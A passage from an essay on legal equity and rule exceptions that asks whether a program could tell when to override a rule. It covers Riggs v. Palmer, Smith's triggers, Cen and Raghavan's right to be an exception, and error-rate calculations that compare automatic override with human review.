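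Courts soon had to apply the exception to unforeseen cases. In *Van Alstyne v. Tuffy* (1918), nothing showed that the killer had acted to get the property, and the court held that this didn't matter. In 2001 New York's highest court considered the case of a husband who had killed his wife. In an opinion by Judge Ciparick, it let his parents inherit what her will expressly left them. In another case, a man was criminally responsible for his mother-in-law's death, and his wife later died too. An appeal court refused to let him inherit the older woman's property through his wife's estate, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* (2014).

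These rulings extended or limited the exception, and a programmer working from *Riggs* alone could not have derived them all. The maxim about profiting from wrongdoing is also not precise enough to settle every case. A woman who carelessly crashes her car and kills her mother has done wrong and stands to inherit, but many people would hesitate to treat her like Elmer.

### What each test would require of a program

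Earl borrowed his question to the imaginary legislator from an old English digest of law. The digest told judges to give the answer that the lawgiver, "being an upright and reasonable man", would have given. A program would therefore need evidence about the real legislators, such as debates, drafts and earlier statutes, and also a view of what an upright person would say, which that evidence can't supply.

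Current language models can easily write the lawgiver's answer, but a program would need a way to choose between asking about the particular case and asking about judges' power to make exceptions. A legislator might say that Elmer should get nothing. The same legislator might also say that judges should not be free to add exceptions to the law of wills, because he would rather let an occasional murderer inherit than have families contest every will in court. Gray's dissent fits the second answer.

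To test for purpose, a program needs a complete list of a rule's purposes and a way to weigh them. The law of wills is meant to carry out people's wishes, but its formalities also protect wills from lawsuits about what the dead wanted. If carrying out wishes always took priority, a court could disinherit a nephew because his aunt would have cut him off had she known he was a gambler. Nunes and colleagues found that language models can recognise a conflict between a rule's wording and its purpose. But the gambler's case also involves this conflict, and most lawyers would still enforce the will.

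A threshold would allow an override only when the injustice is serious enough. Earl quoted the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who reserved exceptions for "absurd consequences manifestly contradictory to common reason". To apply a threshold, a program would need a scale of injustice, perhaps based on surveys, and somebody would have to choose the cut-off.

The size of the injustice is also a poor guide to whether a court should act. Suppose a patient files a good $1 million claim one day after the legal deadline. Her loss is large, but legislators who set deadlines know that some good claims will arrive late. Chancery would have stopped Smith's creditor from collecting a debt twice even if he stood to gain only $500. A program that intervened only when more than $10,000 was at stake would get both cases wrong. It would do better if it also asked whether the legislature had accepted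 this kind of loss when it made the rule, which leads back to the imaginary lawgiver.

A list of recognised grounds for overriding a rule looks easiest to program. Smith reports that English lawyers traditionally confined equity to fraud, accident and mistake. A program would still need definitions of all three and evidence about what people knew and intended. Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century American judge who wrote a treatise on equity, thought no single rule could cover them because they were "of an infinite variety in form, character, and circumstances".

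Smith adds that closing nine out of ten loopholes is sometimes no better than closing none, because people who want to evade a rule will use the tenth. This is much less true of people who are unlucky, like the father with the scalded child, who weren't looking for gaps in the statute. Explicit lists are therefore more promising for accidents than for evasion, because a list that covers nine out of ten kinds of emergency helps most of the people who face one, even though it will never be complete.

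### Smith's second layer

Smith's own theory describes the problems that general rules handle badly, and then the signals that should prompt a court to look more closely. This approach is meant to avoid the need for a complete definition of the cases that need correcting.

Some of these problems involve so many connected interests that changing one has unexpected effects on others. CLS Blue Sky Blog recounts that Fuller compared them to a spider web, where a pull on one strand shifts the tension in the rest. His example was a will that leaves a collection of paintings to two museums without dividing it. The value of each painting to a museum depends on which others it gets, and 30 paintings can be divided in more than a billion ways. A computer could search those divisions faster than a judge, but the museums would have to tell it what they valued.

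Other problems arise when two people's rights conflict, as when a pub plays music next door to a nurse who sleeps during the day. The last kind of problem is opportunism, which Smith defines as undesirable behaviour that is expensive to define, detect and deter with rules made in advance. In *A Safety Valve Model of Equity as Anti-opportunism*, Ayotte, Friedman and Smith present an economic model of contracts in which simple, imperfect rules give the best possible result until opportunists appear.

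A court intervenes in one of these problems only when there is a trigger. Smith's triggers include breach of custom, bad faith and disproportionate hardship. His example of a building that crosses a boundary shows how they combine. Suppose a garage stands six inches over the line. The strip of land is worth $1,000, and moving the garage would cost $80,000. A court would normally order the builder to remove an encroaching building, but here it will refuse because the hardship is so disproportionate. If the builder knew where the line was, he loses that protection and has to move the garage.

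A program could get the two sums from valuers and the position of the line from a surveyor. It would have to infer what the builder knew, perhaps from an email in which the surveyor warned him. That question is difficult, but it is much more definite than whether the result is unjust. The triggers don't have to be perfect, because a false alarm leads only to a closer look. After that, the party who would gain from a lopsided result often has to justify it.

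A program could use Smith's triggers to decide when to consider an exception, but the program or a person would still have to make an open-ended judgement about fairness to decide whether to grant one. The triggers can also miss cases. Smith treats *Riggs* as a case of opportunism because Elmer killed with the law of inheritance in mind. Tuffy apparently had no such plan, so a program that checked only for opportunism would have let the property pass as usual.

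The regress also appears in Smith's account. Courts may overlook unclean hands if the claimant told only a small lie and would otherwise suffer a large injustice. Under one maxim, nobody should use an equitable principle to defeat equity. Smith calls this meta-meta-law because it corrects equity, which itself corrects the law.

This need not make the project hopeless. If a rule gives the wrong result in one case in 100, and its exceptions fix nine-tenths of those, only one case in 1,000 still goes wrong for that reason. Another layer of exceptions might reduce the number further. A builder can stop adding layers when the next one would take more work than the harm from the remaining errors justifies, as long as opportunists aren't looking for those errors to exploit. But exceptions can also apply where they shouldn't, which is the main concern of people who want few overrides or none.

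### The case for few or no overrides

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant describes a servant who agrees to a wage for the year and is paid in money that has since lost much of its value. Kant agreed that the servant had a grievance in equity. But the contract didn't cover the loss, and Kant thought a judge couldn't enforce a claim when nothing definite fixed its terms. A program could use the rate of inflation to calculate how much the servant had lost, but not to decide whether his employer should bear the loss.

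Jeremy Bentham, the English reformer, objected to the power that exceptions give judges. He compared judge-made law to training a dog by waiting until it does something its owner dislikes and then beating it. He wanted a complete written code so that people could learn their duties before they acted. Zahnd lists, among the standard criticisms of equity, the related view that it should disappear as a legal code grows. Computers make a very large code more practical than it was in Bentham's day because nobody has to memorise it, but someone would still have to think of each exception or have a program learn it.

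In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer argued that a rule has no force of its own if it gives way whenever following it wouldn't serve its purpose, because people might as well consult the purpose directly. Rules also divide power between those who make them and those who apply them. A legislature may accept some bad results from a strict rule if it expects officials' exceptions to cause worse ones. Schauer still thought that people applying a rule could properly depart from it when the reasons were especially strong.

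This argument can hold even if the rule is wrong in some cases, because it depends on how reliably the person or program in charge would identify those cases. It is therefore stronger for a program that skilled advocates can sway than for one they can't. It is also stronger for wills, which people make years ahead, than for road emergencies, where hardly anyone plans around the exception.

Opponents of overrides have a harder time appealing to equal treatment. Fining every driver who goes 90 miles per hour treats them all alike, but so does excusing every driver with a bleeding passenger. Inequality arises when only some of the people who deserve an exception get one, perhaps because they could afford better lawyers. A strict rule prevents that kind of inequality, but it means fining even the drivers with good excuses.

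Smith responds to the argument from predictability that equity lets ordinary rules stay simple. If courts correct rare tricks afterwards, legislators don't have to add provisions against them to every statute. Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument for separate courts of equity, which he thought would keep exceptions from spreading into the general rules. The argument works only if overrides stay rare, so it matters how often a program would override a rule by mistake.

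### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that nobody applying a data-driven rule should assume that it suits the person in question. A data-driven rule is one that a program has learned from past cases, such as a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. In their view, the more harm a decision could do, the more confident the decision-maker must be that the person is not an exception.

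Some researchers say that designers usually can't know in advance who the exceptions are, because a designer who could identify them would correct the rule. Some people are exceptions because the training data included few people like them, others because the program is too simple, conditions have changed, or the program lacks a relevant fact. A program can be highly accurate on average and still be wrong about these people.

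Cen and Raghavan ask a decision-maker to consider three things:

- **Individualisation** is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account. A rule for loans that uses age, address and occupation is more individualised than one that uses only age and address.
- **Uncertainty** has two sources. Some of it comes from missing information, so more facts can reduce it. The rest comes from chance or from choices that the person hasn't made yet, which no information can remove.
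- **Harm** determines how much individualisation and certainty the decision requires.

Tailoring decisions more closely to individuals can increase uncertainty. Suppose a program compares each claimant with 10,000 past ones. If it uses ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 combinations, with about ten past claimants for each on average. With 14 facts there are 16,384 combinations, and many claimants have no exact match, so the program has less evidence about similar people even though it has more information about each claimant.

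Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of a program that predicts at birth whether a baby will commit murder. Even if the program used every fact available that day, it would be wrong to lock the baby up for life, because so much of what will happen is unknowable. The same uncertainty might be acceptable in a low-stakes decision.

A correct decision can still violate this right. If a court sentenced people by tossing a coin, some would get the correct sentence, but nobody would have considered whether the method suited them. A careful decision can also respect the right and turn out to be wrong. The distinction matters because many mistakes can't be proved. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail can't show that he would have come to court if released.

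A person contesting a decision would first show that the decision-maker had neglected harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The decision-maker could reply that doing better would have taken significant resources or harmed others disproportionately. The person could then win by proposing a better procedure without those drawbacks. For example, a woman pursued under Robodebt could have pointed out that a yearly average did not show what she earned in any particular fortnight. If the government had replied that checking would cost too much, she could have suggested asking employers for payslips before demanding any money.

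The proposal moves much of the burden of proof to whoever uses the program, but it doesn't specify how much certainty is enough, and it leaves the measurement of harm to other work. It is meant for people whom a prediction may not suit, so it is a poorer fit for the man with the iron ring, since the rule quite certainly applies to him. To cover him, the right would have to include uncertainty about whether the rule ought to apply.

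*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) describes a stricter ideal, in which a decision-maker must assess each person without generalising from earlier cases. Any trained model that gives the same answer to everyone with the same recorded features fails this standard, however many features it uses. Cen and Raghavan noted that most data-driven rules couldn't take in a new kind of fact, whereas a judge can. Language models can too, but they still rely on patterns learned from other cases, as judges largely do.

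### Errors in finding exceptions

Suppose a court applies a rule in 10,000 cases and the result is unjust in 100 of them. A detector catches 90% of the unjust cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. It flags 90 cases that deserve an exception and 495 that don't. Only about 15% of its 585 flags are correct, because unjust results are rare.

Let *m* be the harm from leaving an injustice uncorrected and *w* the harm from a wrong override. Without overrides, the total harm is 100*m*. If the program overrides the rule in every flagged case, the total is 10*m* + 495*w*. Automatic override is better only if 90*m* is more than 495*w*, so an uncorrected injustice must be more than 5.5 times as harmful as a wrong override.

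Whether automatic override does more good than harm depends on the kind of case. Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, automatic override does more good than harm for people like the man with the iron ring. In a dispute over a debt, one party gains what the other loses, so the two errors are about equally bad and automatic override does far more harm than good.

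Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few injustices. If the detector wrongly flagged 2.5% of ordinary cases instead of 5%, the required ratio would fall from 5.5 to 2.75. If it caught every unjust case but raised just as many false alarms, the ratio would fall only to 4.95. The rarity of injustice affects the ratio even more. If the rule were unjust in ten cases instead of 100, the ratio would be about 55.

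Sending the flagged cases to a person changes the calculation. Suppose a reviewer grants an exception in 80% of the cases that deserve one and 5% of those that don't, and that the burden of reading a file is a tenth of the harm of a wrong override. The last column of the table shows, for each arrangement, how many times worse a missed injustice must be than a wrong override for the arrangement to be better than having no overrides.

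| Arrangement | Injustices corrected | Wrong overrides | Files read | Required ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program overrides every flagged case | 90 | 495 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Reviewer decides the flagged cases | 72 | 25 | 585 | 1.2 |
| Reviewer decides every case | 80 | 495 | 10,000 | 18.7 |

Combining the program with the reviewer works better than using either alone, although it corrects fewer injustices. Even for ordinary debts, the combination is nearly worth its cost, and it would be worth it if reading a file cost half as much.

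These figures assume that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the program's, which is optimistic. The 495 false alarms are cases that look like exceptions, so a person is likely to find them difficult too. If the reviewer wrongly granted 30% of them, the required ratio would rise to 2.9. If she approved everything the program flagged, all 495 wrong overrides would remain, and the court would also have to pay for her review. Litigants could make things worse by learning which facts trigger a flag and adding them to their claims.

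Researchers don't seem to have measured these two error rates for human judges. Cases in which an heir murdered the testator offer a rough comparison, because American courts faced much the same question repeatedly. According to *Self-Made Heirship Through Murder*, an old article in the *St. Louis Law Review*, they disagreed sharply where the statute was silent. In one state, the judges ruled unanimously one way, then reheard the case and ruled unanimously the other way. Many good judges therefore got the question wrong, whichever answer was right.

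In the damages-cap experiment, Wyoming's rule bound five federal judges to apply the cap, and two of them openly made an exception. That is a 40% detection rate if the exception was justified and a 40% false-alarm rate if it wasn't. GPT-5 always applied the cap there, so it was either wrong every time or right every time. Five judges are too few to establish a rate, but the result doesn't suggest that people come close to the imaginary detector's 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate.

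Human errors may still do less damage because they vary. Cen and Raghavan point out that one employer may overlook a candidate whom another hires, whereas a widely used program can reject the same person everywhere. If a judge misses 20% of the people who deserve an exception, and a second judge with the same error rate hears every appeal independently, only 4% of those people lose twice. An appeal to another copy of the same program would rarely help. But judges aren't fully independent, because they read the same precedents and often defer to one another, as the Dutch parents found when they appealed.
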